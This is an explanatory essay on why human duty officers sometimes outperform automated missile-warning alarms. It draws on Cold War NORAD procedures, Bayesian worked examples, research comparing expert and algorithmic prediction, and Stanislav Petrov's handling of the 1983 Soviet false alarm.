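# Why human operators sometimes outperform automated alert systems: the role of context in missile warning decisions

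## How does a missile alarm become a decision?

An early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and communication links that detects and reports missile launches. The United States and the Soviet Union built theirs during the Cold War so that their leaders would learn of a nuclear attack before the warheads landed. Both systems have reported attacks that were not happening, but so far nobody has fired a missile because of such a false alarm. Harold Brown, the American defense secretary, largely credited the staff who read the data. After a run of false alarms in 1979 and 1980, he warned President Jimmy Carter to expect more, but argued that these "human safeguards" would keep them from doing irreversible harm. His advice appears among the declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

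People may do better than the alarm because they know what is going on in the world, while a machine has only its input data. This popular explanation doesn't distinguish between several kinds of knowledge, and which of them a person can use depends on their position in the chain and how many minutes are left.

### From the satellite to the President

The American system of 1980 is the easiest to follow because its records are public. US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated it that year and, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), divided it into sensors, the computers and links that carry the data, and the command posts where officers decide what the data mean.

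Satellites with infrared sensors would have given the first sign of an attack by detecting the heat of burning rocket motors. The system compared that heat signature with those of earlier Soviet launches. Minutes later, the missiles would have come within range of ground radars. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, with stations in Greenland, England and Alaska, covered intercontinental missiles. The newer Pave Paws radars, in Massachusetts and California, covered missiles fired from submarines.

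Four command posts received the results. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, judged whether North America was under attack. The other three were Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws radars sent their data directly to all four. Every other radar sent data only to NORAD, which passed its analysis on to the other posts. In a submarine attack, a duty officer at the Pentagon (the person on shift who first judges whether a report is real) could therefore compare two displays, one from the sensors and one from NORAD. For the radar track of an intercontinental missile, the officer depended on NORAD alone.

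NORAD processed warning data with 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's thesis, describes four specialist centres inside Cheyenne Mountain where staff added what they knew. One centre called the sensor sites to ask whether they had registered a launch. Another checked the object against more than 4,000 already in space. A third reported solar activity, and an intelligence centre supplied anything that might explain the signal, such as notice of a scheduled test launch. The commander's judgement therefore drew on a good deal besides sensor data.

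Marsh also assigned a number of minutes to each step, assuming a flight of 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile and 12 minutes for one fired from a submarine about 1,000 miles offshore.

| Step | Time it takes | Minutes left, intercontinental missile | Minutes left, submarine missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite report gives place and direction of launch | about 2 min | 28 | 10 |
| System labels the event a threat or no threat | 0.5 min | 27.5 | 9.5 |
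| Radar confirms | 3–7 min | 20.5–24.5 | 2.5–6.5 |
| NORAD's commander gives an assessment | 0.5 min | 20–24 | 2–6 |
| President decides, if a launch then takes 3 minutes | whatever remains | 17–21 to decide | 0–3 to decide |
| President decides, if a launch then takes 6 minutes | whatever remains | 14–18 to decide | none |

Marsh thought crews would need at least three minutes to carry out a launch order, and more realistically six, because shock and disbelief would slow them. Even six may be too low, since in a 1975 RAND study in a collection from the National Security Archive (2019), American Minuteman missiles reach high altitude about seven minutes after the President's decision.

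Other estimates leave the President far less time. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, understood the limit to be three to seven minutes, according to a memoir by his former staff member Robert Gates. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it at two or three minutes at best, even for missiles that take half an hour to arrive. When Marsh adds consultation to her timeline, she allows a minute or two for each round, which is probably optimistic for officials who have just been woken.

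Most of the hardware has changed since 1980. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly declassified 2011 rulebook from US Strategic Command, which is now responsible for American nuclear forces. By 2011, the newer Space-Based Infrared System satellites were working alongside the old ones, and there were upgraded radars in Greenland, England and California, with an older radar still in service in North Dakota. The sequence is still infrared first, then radar, then people. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still describes the American system as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data.

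### Sensitive detectors and the second signal

Hart and Goldwater noted that events in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce infrared readings similar to a rocket motor's, and Marsh mentions reflected sunlight. Designers therefore have to choose how closely a reading must resemble a missile's before the system reports it. Requiring a close match reduces false reports from reflections, but the system might then miss a real missile with an unusual plume. That would be a missed attack, meaning a real attack that the system does not report or that people dismiss. With a looser match, the system will catch nearly every launch but also report many reflections. Hart and Goldwater assumed that the system must not miss any launch, so the detectors have to be sensitive and the operators have to identify the false alarms.

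Marsh sets out the same choice as a matrix with two errors, failing to retaliate against a real attack and retaliating when there is none. She writes that reducing the chance of one must raise the chance of the other. That is true for a given sensor, but adding a better sensor, or a second one of a different type, can reduce both chances for the system as a whole.

Under the 2011 rulebook that Hayes analysed, the rate of anomalous reports is adjustable, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated". The right rate depends on what the warning is for. Commanders in a war zone, who may have very little time before a short-range missile arrives, have chosen to accept more false reports in exchange for speed. The rulebook does not allow this trade-off for warnings that go to the President.

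The main American remedy for false alarms is to check a second kind of sensor. The military calls this "dual phenomenology", meaning that two different physical effects have to indicate the same launch. Infrared sensors detect heat, while radar detects echoes from solid objects. Sunlight reflected into a satellite's infrared sensor can look like a launch, but it produces no radar echo. In 1960 a radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon, which has no rocket plume for an infrared sensor to detect.

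Marsh made a rough calculation of how much this reduces the risk of a mistaken launch. The calculation assumes that serious false alarms arrive at random, at an average rate λ of one a year, and that the United States would launch only if false alarms on both types of sensor overlapped for at least three minutes. With a 30-minute flight, the second false alarm has to begin within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−27λ), with λ measured per minute, which for small values is close to 27λ. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance is about 27/525,600, or 0.00005. At one alarm a year, the expected wait for such a coincidence is about 19,500 years. If the President were willing to act on a single type of sensor, the wait could be as short as one year.

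Nearly all of that gain depends on the assumption that the two false alarms are independent. RAND researchers have pointed out that some events could look genuine on both satellites and radars, such as launches by the growing number of countries with ballistic missiles. In such a case, both sensors are detecting a real missile. Radar tracking helps by predicting where it will land, but detection by both sensors is still much stronger evidence that something is in flight than that a war has started.

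### The three conferences

When a signal looked threatening or ambiguous, the four command posts conferred. The first level was the missile display conference, in which the duty officers compared their information and NORAD's commander decided whether there was a threat. If he thought there might be, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officials, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started precautions to help forces survive. The last level was the missile attack conference, which included the President. According to Marsh, NORAD's commander would report either high or low confidence in the warning, and high confidence required data from more than one family of sensors.

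Hart and Goldwater published the counts. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine missile display conferences and 78 on detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 and 69. Officers held four threat assessment conferences in the two years, prompted by a falling rocket body, simulated data in NORAD's computers, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. (GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference, for a recurrence of the chip fault three days later. NORAD's own figures, which Marsh obtained, agree with the senators.)

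A routine conference is not a false alarm, since officers called one when, for instance, engineers moved a sensor and odd readings were likely to follow. The distinction greatly affects how dangerous the system looks. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's data to estimate that, if the superpowers were prepared to fire on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Marsh had already objected to an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey because it treated conferences on possible threats as false alarms. Those conferences rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, but she attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet testing and new rules about when to confer.

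Marsh seems to have the better case on the numbers. From 1981 to 1983, officers evaluated 659 possible threats, and none led to a threat assessment conference. But these figures come mostly from ordinary days, and Wallace and his colleagues were asking about a crisis, when officers might respond differently to the same signal.

The famous incidents were a small share of the possible threats to North America that duty officers handled. In 1979 and early 1980, such threats came up between one and three times a week, and nearly all went no further than the first conference.

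### Launch on warning

The pressure to decide quickly comes from a government's choice about when to strike back. It can wait until an attack has landed and retaliate with whatever survives, which would mostly be submarines at sea and bombers already in the air. Or it can adopt launch on warning, a policy of being ready to fire after detecting an attack but before it lands.

The argument for launch on warning is that land-based missiles sit in silos at known locations, so a President who waits may lose them if the silos cannot withstand a strike. The argument against it is that a missile, unlike a bomber, cannot be recalled. Waiting also tests the alarm better than any sensor can, because if the predicted time of impact passes and nothing has exploded, the alarm was false. Marsh noticed this and called the extra minutes a possible "blessing in disguise". A government that launches on warning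 gives up this test, so someone has to recognise a false alarm while the supposed missiles are still in the air.

According to the National Security Archive (2001), the first warning radars gave the United States about fifteen minutes' notice and a rudimentary ability to launch on warning, and the infrared satellites of the early 1970s made that option more robust. Planners wrote it into the war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, thought this weakened an older safeguard, which was to confirm first that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

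Official documents often use the phrase "launch under attack" instead of "launch on warning". In Marsh's usage, only launch under attack requires confirmation by both infrared and radar. Lewis uses "launch under attack" for any option to fire after Russian missiles have taken off and before they reach their targets. Under either definition, the American missiles leave before the first warhead lands, and the President still has to give the order.

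### Four kinds of context

What can a duty officer draw on in those few minutes? "Context" is the usual answer, but the word covers four kinds of knowledge.

A cross-check compares the alarm with a separate sensor or data channel. In June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, but the sensors had registered nothing. A computer could also make that comparison, since it requires no knowledge of current events.

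System knowledge is what an operator knows about how the warning system works and fails. An officer who has heard that engineers moved a satellite that morning will be slower to believe a strange reading from it that afternoon.

An attack expectation is a belief about what a real attack would look like. In the same June incident, the number of missiles on the screens kept changing in an order that no real launch would follow, and officers took this as a sign of error. Expectations can also concern the size of an attack. Marsh considered a massive launch strong evidence of a real attack and a single missile harder to judge. The reliability of these expectations depends on how well the officer understands the enemy's plans.

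Political context is the state of relations, current events and apparent motives that make an attack more or less likely. A report of incoming missiles during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was more credible than the same report in a quiet year. This context can make people too quick or too slow to believe a warning. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued that if the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had come at a time of serious tension with Moscow, more nervous officials might have launched bombers, or done worse. Marsh worried that decades without an attack might leave officers and Presidents too slow to believe in a real one.

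## Why might an operator know something the alarm system does not?

A warning computer raises an alarm based on a fixed set of inputs. The duty officer knows some relevant facts that are not among those inputs, so the officer can sometimes be right about whether an attack is under way when the alarm is wrong.

It's hard to dispute that officers can use information the computer lacks, but this doesn't show that they are right more often than alarms, or that the extra information is any good. An officer who overrules a correct alarm on a bad hunch is also using something the computer didn't have. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because a satellite system reports that certain readings resemble a launch, while the officer has to judge whether a war has started. Some of the officers' apparent superiority comes from this difference in tasks.

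Popular accounts of missile warning tend to credit intuition. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017) attributed Stanislav Petrov's 1983 decision, the best-known Soviet case, to "a guess and gut instinct". Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) recommends balancing intuition with reason and logic. A gut feeling may well rest on facts that the computer lacked, but calling it instinct makes those facts hard to identify.

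*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* makes a related argument, treating sensor signals as one imperfect source of information among several. The economists Iakovlev and Liang (2024) give the clearest general version in *The Value of Context*, with examples mainly from medicine and hiring. They point out that unless an algorithm's inputs are exhaustive, an extra fact can change what those inputs mean. Dizziness, for example, is less alarming in a patient who is fasting. An officer who knows that engineers have just moved a satellite has the same kind of extra fact.

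### Bayes' rule and a worked example

How far should an extra fact move the officer? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence come from the prior probability, which is how likely an attack seemed before the alarm sounded. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if an attack is real, divided by its probability if there is no attack. The evidence makes an attack more likely if this ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

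Suppose a hypothetical alarm system reports 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 period in 10,000. (If a period is an hour, that is a little under one false alarm a year.) The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900.

In a calm year, the prior probability of an attack in any one period might be 1 in 10 million. Multiplying by 9,900 gives odds of about 0.001 to 1, so even after the alarm the probability of an attack is only about 0.1%. In a grave crisis, the prior might be 1 in 1,000. The same alarm then gives odds of about 9.9 to 1, or a probability of about 91%.

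The officer then gets two more clues. First, the alarm shows only five missiles, and the officer believes a real attack would almost certainly involve many more, so this clue has a likelihood ratio of 0.02. Second, the radar detects nothing after the missiles should have come into range. If the radar misses about 5% of real attacks, this clue has a likelihood ratio of 0.05.

| Evidence so far | Probability of attack, calm year | Probability of attack, crisis |
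|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| The alarm sounds (ratio 9,900) | 0.1% | 91% |
| It shows only five missiles (ratio 0.02) | 0.002% | 17% |
| The radar is silent (ratio 0.05) | 0.0001% | 1% |

In the crisis column, the two clues change an attack from probable to improbable. An officer who knows both facts and gives each roughly the right weight can reach this conclusion without any special talent.

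A real attack in a calm year would also look 0.1% likely after the first alarm, so an officer who stopped there would dismiss it. This is why confirmation by a second sensor is so useful. If the radar also has a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 and it reports missiles, the ratio is 9,500, and the calm-year probability rises from 0.1% to about 90%.

Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the clues are independent once we know whether there is an attack, so that learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. The five missiles and the silent radar may not be independent in this way. A radar that would detect 95% of large attacks might miss a salvo of five half the time. If the satellite has reported only five missiles, the radar's silence would have a ratio of about 0.5 instead of 0.05, and the final probability in the crisis would be 9% instead of 1%. It's also easy to count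 the same fact twice, for instance by choosing a low prior because relations are good and then treating good relations as a further clue.

The officer's clues have less effect when the alarm is more reliable. If engineers cut the false alarm rate tenfold, the probability of an attack given the crisis alarm is 99%, and the same two clues, again treated as independent, lower it only to 9%. This is appropriate if the new rate is correct, but if people wrongly believe the system has improved, they will give too little weight to good evidence against an attack. This may be one reason to take seriously the conclusion of *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (2006) that upgrading Russia's early-warning system would probably make an accidental launch more likely.

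### How much the prior matters

Bruce Blair wrote in *De-alerting Strategic Forces* that Russia's warning system had decayed since the Cold War and become more prone to false alarms. Yet he judged that Russia and the United States normally ran a somewhat lower risk of launching by mistake than they had then, because better relations had made them readier to discount signs of an attack. In terms of the example, the alarm had become weaker evidence, but the prior had also fallen. He added that the risk would "spike upwards" in a nuclear confrontation.

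The prior probability of an attack can change much faster than the weapons do. Blair and Steinbruner (1991), in *The Effects of Warning on Strategic Stability*, observed that Western governments had come to regard a Soviet invasion of Western Europe as practically impossible once political alignments shifted, even though neither side had yet withdrawn the forces that had caused the fear.

According to Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, which covers the signs that an enemy is preparing to attack. Positive indications from any two of the three could justify a high-confidence warning. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quote this passage in their *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”* and liken the intelligence estimate to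 a Bayesian prior.

Counting positive indications only partly resembles Bayes' rule, because it is cruder than multiplying odds. Suppose intelligence is alarming and a satellite reports a launch. Two of the three indications are then positive, so confidence is high. Bayes' rule also gives a high probability of attack in the crisis example, 91%. But if the radar then stays silent when it should be detecting missiles, the probability drops to about 33%, while the count is still two out of three. Blair saw the danger that tension plus one false alarm could convince NORAD of an attack.

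Political tension could also change how a fault was interpreted. In a crisis, NORAD would have treated the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a positive sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it. In a quiet month, it would have treated the same outage as a maintenance problem. Political context can therefore affect the likelihood ratios as well as the prior, and in principle bad relations and a broken sensor could together have produced a high-confidence warning.

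NORAD's assessment already included political information by a set procedure, so context did not come only from an operator's own knowledge. In a crisis, that information would have made a false alarm more convincing.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl supplied the standard example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema this week. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg can ignore the prediction. The injury is easy to verify, and everyone would agree that it makes the trip much less likely. In Bayes' terms, its likelihood ratio is close to zero. It is also so rare that whoever built the formula had no reason to include it.

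A missile warning officer can learn a decisive fact that the alarm system doesn't take into account, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. One such fact is that the missiles on the screen come from simulated data. But Meehl didn't mean the example as a general licence to overrule formulas, and he spent much of his career showing how seldom experts beat them.

In 1943 Theodore Sarbin tested almost directly whether people predict better when they have information a formula lacks. He compared college counsellors with an equation for predicting new students' grades. The equation used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus further tests, a personality inventory, an interviewer's notes and an eight-page form about the student's background. They also met each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's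 grades significantly worse.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, summarised 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's, on questions of health and human behaviour from psychiatric diagnosis to parole violations. They treated the two as roughly tied unless the difference was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were rough ties. Experience and professional training made little difference.

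In most of these studies, the experts had all of the formula's information and some more, and the formula never had more than they did. So the typical expert was in the duty officer's position, with the machine's inputs and some outside facts, and still did no better than the formula. Grove and Meehl looked for a field in which experts reliably won and found none. They attributed the eight exceptions to a mix of chance and the experts' extra information.

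Grove and Meehl think the extra facts probably helped the experts draw level in many of the 64 ties, so these results don't show that the facts were worthless. The trouble seems to be how people combine facts. A person may give a vivid detail too much weight or weigh the same detail differently from one day to the next. An officer could therefore have important information that the computer lacks and still misjudge what it implies.

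The broken leg is therefore a demanding standard. Most outside facts are more like the counsellors' interviews, which felt informative but added little. A cross-check with another sensor or knowledge of a specific fault may meet the standard, but an impression that the other side's leaders have seemed nervous lately probably doesn't.

### What Iakovlev and Liang prove

The studies of experts measure the value of the extra facts together with the skill of the people using them. Iakovlev and Liang isolate the value of the facts by assuming that both the human and the algorithm draw correct conclusions from whatever they observe.

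In Iakovlev and Liang's model, *n* yes-or-no facts describe each case. Both evaluators receive a few standard ones, such as a patient's symptoms. The algorithm also receives a large share of the remaining facts, the same ones for every case. The human can take in fewer but can choose different ones each time, as a doctor does by following up on an answer. Iakovlev and Liang define the value of context as the largest improvement any such choice could bring over the standard facts alone. This definition favors the human, since real conversations don't always uncover the most useful facts.

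They prove that the expected value of context shrinks to zero as *n* grows, under two assumptions. The first is that nobody knows beforehand which nonstandard facts matter or which way they point. The second is that adding more facts does not make the outcome more predictable overall, though the outcome can depend on them in more complicated ways.

A larger *n* has two opposing effects in the proof. It gives the human more combinations of facts to choose from, which raises the chance of finding a revealing one, but it also leaves more facts unobserved, and the human has to average over all the values they might take. If there are 20 facts, none of them standard, and the human can learn at most two, there are 211 possible selections. Each leaves at least 18 facts unknown, which can combine in at least 2^18, or 262,144, ways. If outcomes vary independently across those combinations with standard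 deviation σ, their average has a standard deviation of at most σ/512. On average, even the best of the 211 selections would then move the estimate by less than 0.01σ.

As *n* grows, the number of selections rises exponentially, but the best of many random draws improves slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Averaging shrinks each draw exponentially, which outweighs this improvement.

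It follows that someone who wants an accurate evaluation should prefer the algorithm once there are enough facts, and "enough" can be a small number. If the human observes 10% of the facts and the algorithm 90%, then under mild conditions 14 facts will do. (The preference reverses for someone who would rather not be assessed accurately, such as a risk-averse worker whose pay depends on the evaluation.)

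The first assumption fails when people know beforehand how a fact affects the outcome, as everyone does with a broken leg and a trip to the cinema. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient who lived near Chernobyl at the time of the 1986 disaster and knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease. Mentioning it is valuable however many other facts there are. Context also keeps its value when the relevant facts are few enough for the human to learn them all. The model leaves out information that the algorithm cannot get, which is a large omission for anyone applying it to a warning computer of 1980.

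Still, the theorem helps to distinguish kinds of context. A radar that detects nothing has a known effect on the odds of an attack, as does the news that engineers are working on a satellite. But the angle of the sun can reverse the meaning of an infrared reading. Context has high value in a similar example from Iakovlev and Liang, where one hidden fact determines whether a standard fact is good or bad news.

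Political news is often closer to their first assumption. An officer might know of a cancelled summit, a troop exercise, a harsh speech and many other things, and few people could have said beforehand what each implied about an attack that night. An ultimatum that expires at midnight is an exception, but the theorem gives least reason to value context like a general feel for the political situation.

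### Testing whether experts add anything

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have information the algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an outcome that depends on two quantities. The algorithm receives only the first and uses it precisely. The expert observes both but registers only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm may well make better forecasts, even though only the expert's forecasts reflect the second quantity.

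Researchers can test whether an expert knows something beyond the recorded inputs, which comparing accuracy would not reveal. They pair up cases whose inputs are nearly identical, so that an algorithm would treat them alike. Then they swap the expert's two forecasts at random within each pair, and repeat this to build many altered datasets. If the expert knows nothing beyond the inputs, the swaps should make no systematic difference. If the real forecasts fit the outcomes better than nearly all of the swapped ones, the expert is probably using something that the inputs don't contain.

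They applied the test to emergency-room decisions to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Hospitals can use a nine-input risk score for these decisions, and the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians. Yet the test gave strong evidence that the physicians' decisions contained information that the score lacked.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, extend the idea from matched pairs to larger groups. They sort cases into groups within which no model of a chosen type can usefully predict the outcome. If an expert's forecasts still vary with the outcomes inside a group, they contain information that the models do not capture, and a simple equation can use them to improve on every model of that type. They prove that this reduces squared error by at least four times the square of the covariance between forecast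 and outcome, minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping.

In a test on chest X-rays, the physicians were no better than the algorithms on average. But human judgement improved the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify those patients in advance. This supports a modest version of the argument that people have information the algorithm lacks, in which they help with particular cases but would do harm if they overruled the algorithm everywhere.

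### Is missile warning an exception?

All this evidence comes from fields with many cases and known outcomes, such as whether a parolee reoffended or a lung had collapsed. Nobody has recorded what a warning system does during a real nuclear attack, so nobody can fit a formula that distinguishes real attacks from false alarms. Ford (2010) recalls in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* that the strategist Herman Kahn said everybody in this field is a theorist.

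Grove and Meehl considered the objection that practitioners often have no formula. They accepted that people can't use one they don't have, but pointed out that a formula needn't come from data. Experts can choose the factors and give them all equal weight, as in NORAD's rule of two indications out of three, and such formulas often do remarkably well. So people can write a formula for missile warning even though there have been no attacks, but they can't find out whether it is better than the officer.

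The officer's judgement is equally hard to check. The swapping test can detect nothing in the record of alarms, because the true outcome is "no attack" each time and exchanging two officers' judgements leaves their total error the same. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at the screen would also have a perfect record. Ford cites a related problem that Scott Sagan calls "the catch 22 of close calls". A false alarm that ends safely may show that the safeguards work, or only that we have been lucky so far.

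The shortage of data is less severe for some parts of the calculation. Each likelihood ratio divides the probability of the evidence during an attack by its probability without one. Data for the second probability are plentiful, since American officers evaluated possible threats every week. For sensors, test launches also supply some of the data for the first, because a missile's plume heats an infrared detector in much the same way whether or not the missile carries a warhead. Engineers can therefore estimate how often a radar would miss a missile that a satellite has detected. They can also test whether officers can reliably tell real launches from glitches, since there have been many of both.

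Cross-checks and system knowledge depend on experience in missile warning, as they do in other fields. Studies of experts suggest writing the checks into a procedure wherever possible. The main exception is a fault that nobody foresaw, because no procedure covers it and the officer has to reason from a general understanding of the equipment.

When an operator relies on expectations about what an attack would look like, the numerator of the ratio is a guess about the enemy's plans, because there are no data on how often a nuclear attack begins with five missiles. The ratio of 0.02 in the worked example would be about right if the attacker meant to destroy the other side's forces in one strike, but far too low if the attacker planned to fire a few missiles at command posts first.

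Political context has the weakest basis, because it mostly enters through the prior probability of an attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that figures drawn from so little evidence may be "fuzzy". *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* seeks a firmer basis in combat deaths from past wars, but knowing how deadly wars tend to be is little help in judging whether one is starting now.

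Barrett and colleagues faced the same shortage when they estimated how likely leaders are to launch after a serious false alarm, so their estimates mostly reflect how little is known. They started by treating every launch probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, which gives an average of one half. For calm periods they had one usable case, a Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995, and its peaceful outcome lowered the average to one in three. For a crisis they had no cases, so the average stayed at one half.

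On the same night, two careful officers could estimate the chance of an attack before any alarm at 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000, and no record of past attacks would show which estimate was closer. After the same alarm, the first officer would put the chance at 0.1% and the second at 91%.

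## What did Stanislav Petrov rely on in September 1983?

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning computer signalled that the United States had launched one missile from Montana, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The reasons he gave afterwards were mostly about missiles and equipment, and some were much better than others, although people often cite him as proof that someone who understands the wider situation will do better than a machine.

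### How sunlight became five missiles

The computer belonged to Oko ("eye"), a system of satellites that watched the American missile fields. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains how it worked. Oko's infrared sensors could detect a burning rocket motor against the black of space, but not against the surface of the Earth. Each satellite therefore followed an elongated orbit that carried it almost 40,000 km above the northern hemisphere, where it viewed the missile fields at a very shallow angle, along the edge of the planet. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, a missile would stand out against space once it had climbed five or ten miles.

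Each satellite could maintain this view for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four. The system was designed for up to nine, and Podvig's list of launches and failures implies that seven were working that September.

The shallow angle should also have prevented false alarms. Sunlight reflected from clouds or snow had to pass through a lot of air to reach the satellite, and air absorbs infrared. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out why this failed. When the siren sounded, the satellite Cosmos 1382, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were lined up. This can happen near an equinox, and clouds then reflect sunlight in one direction, like mirrors, instead of scattering it. If the clouds were also very high, there was little air above them to absorb the light. As different clouds caught the sun, the computer reported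 one launch after another.

The clouds are a "guess", in the word that Forden and his colleagues use. But Podvig also reports a later finding that the software could not cope properly with reflections of the sun. The next year, the Soviet Union stationed a satellite over the Atlantic, which gave it a second angle on the same missile fields. (One semi-official Russian history dates the alarm to July 1983. Podvig suspects an error, and the equinox alignment is another reason to prefer September.)

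### From the siren to the all-clear

Petrov knew the Oko warning system unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which relies mainly on a book by the journalist David Hoffman, describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time tuning Oko's programs. He also took regular 12-hour shifts in the control bunker, south of Moscow, to keep up with how the system was running.

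Thirty years later, Petrov described the night for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". A minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth, and the message changed to "missile strike". No rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that any delay would leave his leaders less time.

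The computer had already sent an alert to the General Staff, Petrov told Hoffman in an interview quoted with a reprint of Forden, Podvig and Postol's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001). He therefore couldn't have refused to pass the alarm on, as some accounts say he did, but he could tell the General Staff whether he thought it was real. Forden and his colleagues infer from his account that General Staff officers were calling to ask him for that judgement.

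Petrov had some help from a group the BBC calls satellite radar operators, probably the people watching the satellite's pictures, who told him they had registered no missiles. Less than five minutes after the alert began, he had decided it was false. He telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later nothing had exploded, and he knew he had been right.

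### Petrov's reasons

In his interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for disbelieving the computer. The table sorts them by the kinds of context described earlier and gives an estimate of how much he could have learned from each in the first five minutes.

| Reason | Kind of context | Value in the first five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Five missiles were too few for an attack | Attack expectation | High, if his briefings were right about American plans |
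| Oko was new and he knew it had flaws | System knowledge | Moderate |
| The alert had passed 28 or 29 checks, which seemed too good | System knowledge | Hard to judge |
| Observers saw no missiles in the satellite's pictures | Cross-check | Moderate, because the pictures came from the same satellite |
| Ground radars detected nothing | Cross-check | Almost none, because missiles would still have been out of range |
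| "A funny feeling in my gut" | Unclear | Perhaps the other reasons combined |

Petrov relied mainly on the number of missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016). His briefings had taught him to expect a massive attack. Forden quotes him as saying, "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles."

Petrov's expectation that an attack would begin with many missiles would have misled him if the United States had started by firing a few at command posts, a danger the Soviet military prepared for by keeping backup posts. But missiles from Montana would have been a poor choice for such a strike, since a submarine can fire from much closer. So his expectation was probably sound for the alarm he faced.

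The rule would not have helped with a bigger error. Forden thinks that if the sun had produced hundreds of false launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles by mistake. The rule also didn't require a human, since an engineer could have programmed the computer to flag an alarm of five missiles as suspect. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, notes that the warning system already graded its alarms, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch.

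Petrov had good reasons to distrust Oko. The military had put the system on full duty only in 1982, and according to Russia Matters it was not fully ready even then. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The early satellites also carried explosives that went off if a satellite lost contact with the ground, and these had destroyed 11 of 31 satellites by the time engineers removed the charges in 1983. However, losing contact is a different fault from reporting launches that never happened. Petrov had grounds for general suspicion, but he did not know that the sun was shining off clouds in Montana, so he lacked the kind of decisive fact that Meehl illustrated with the broken leg.

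He also told the BBC that the strength of the alert made him suspicious. The signal had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he was "not quite sure" that this was possible in the circumstances. This argument is odd because a real launch ought to pass the checks too. It makes sense only if he thought a real launch would usually fail some of them, and he didn't explain why.

The observers gave Petrov a better reason to doubt the alarm. Besides its main telescope, each satellite carried smaller ones that probably gave a wide view of the Earth in infrared and visible light, and operators used these pictures as a second channel. This was a real but only partly independent check, because both channels viewed the same place from the same satellite. According to Petrov, the rules required him to decide from the computer's output and treated the observers as only a support service.

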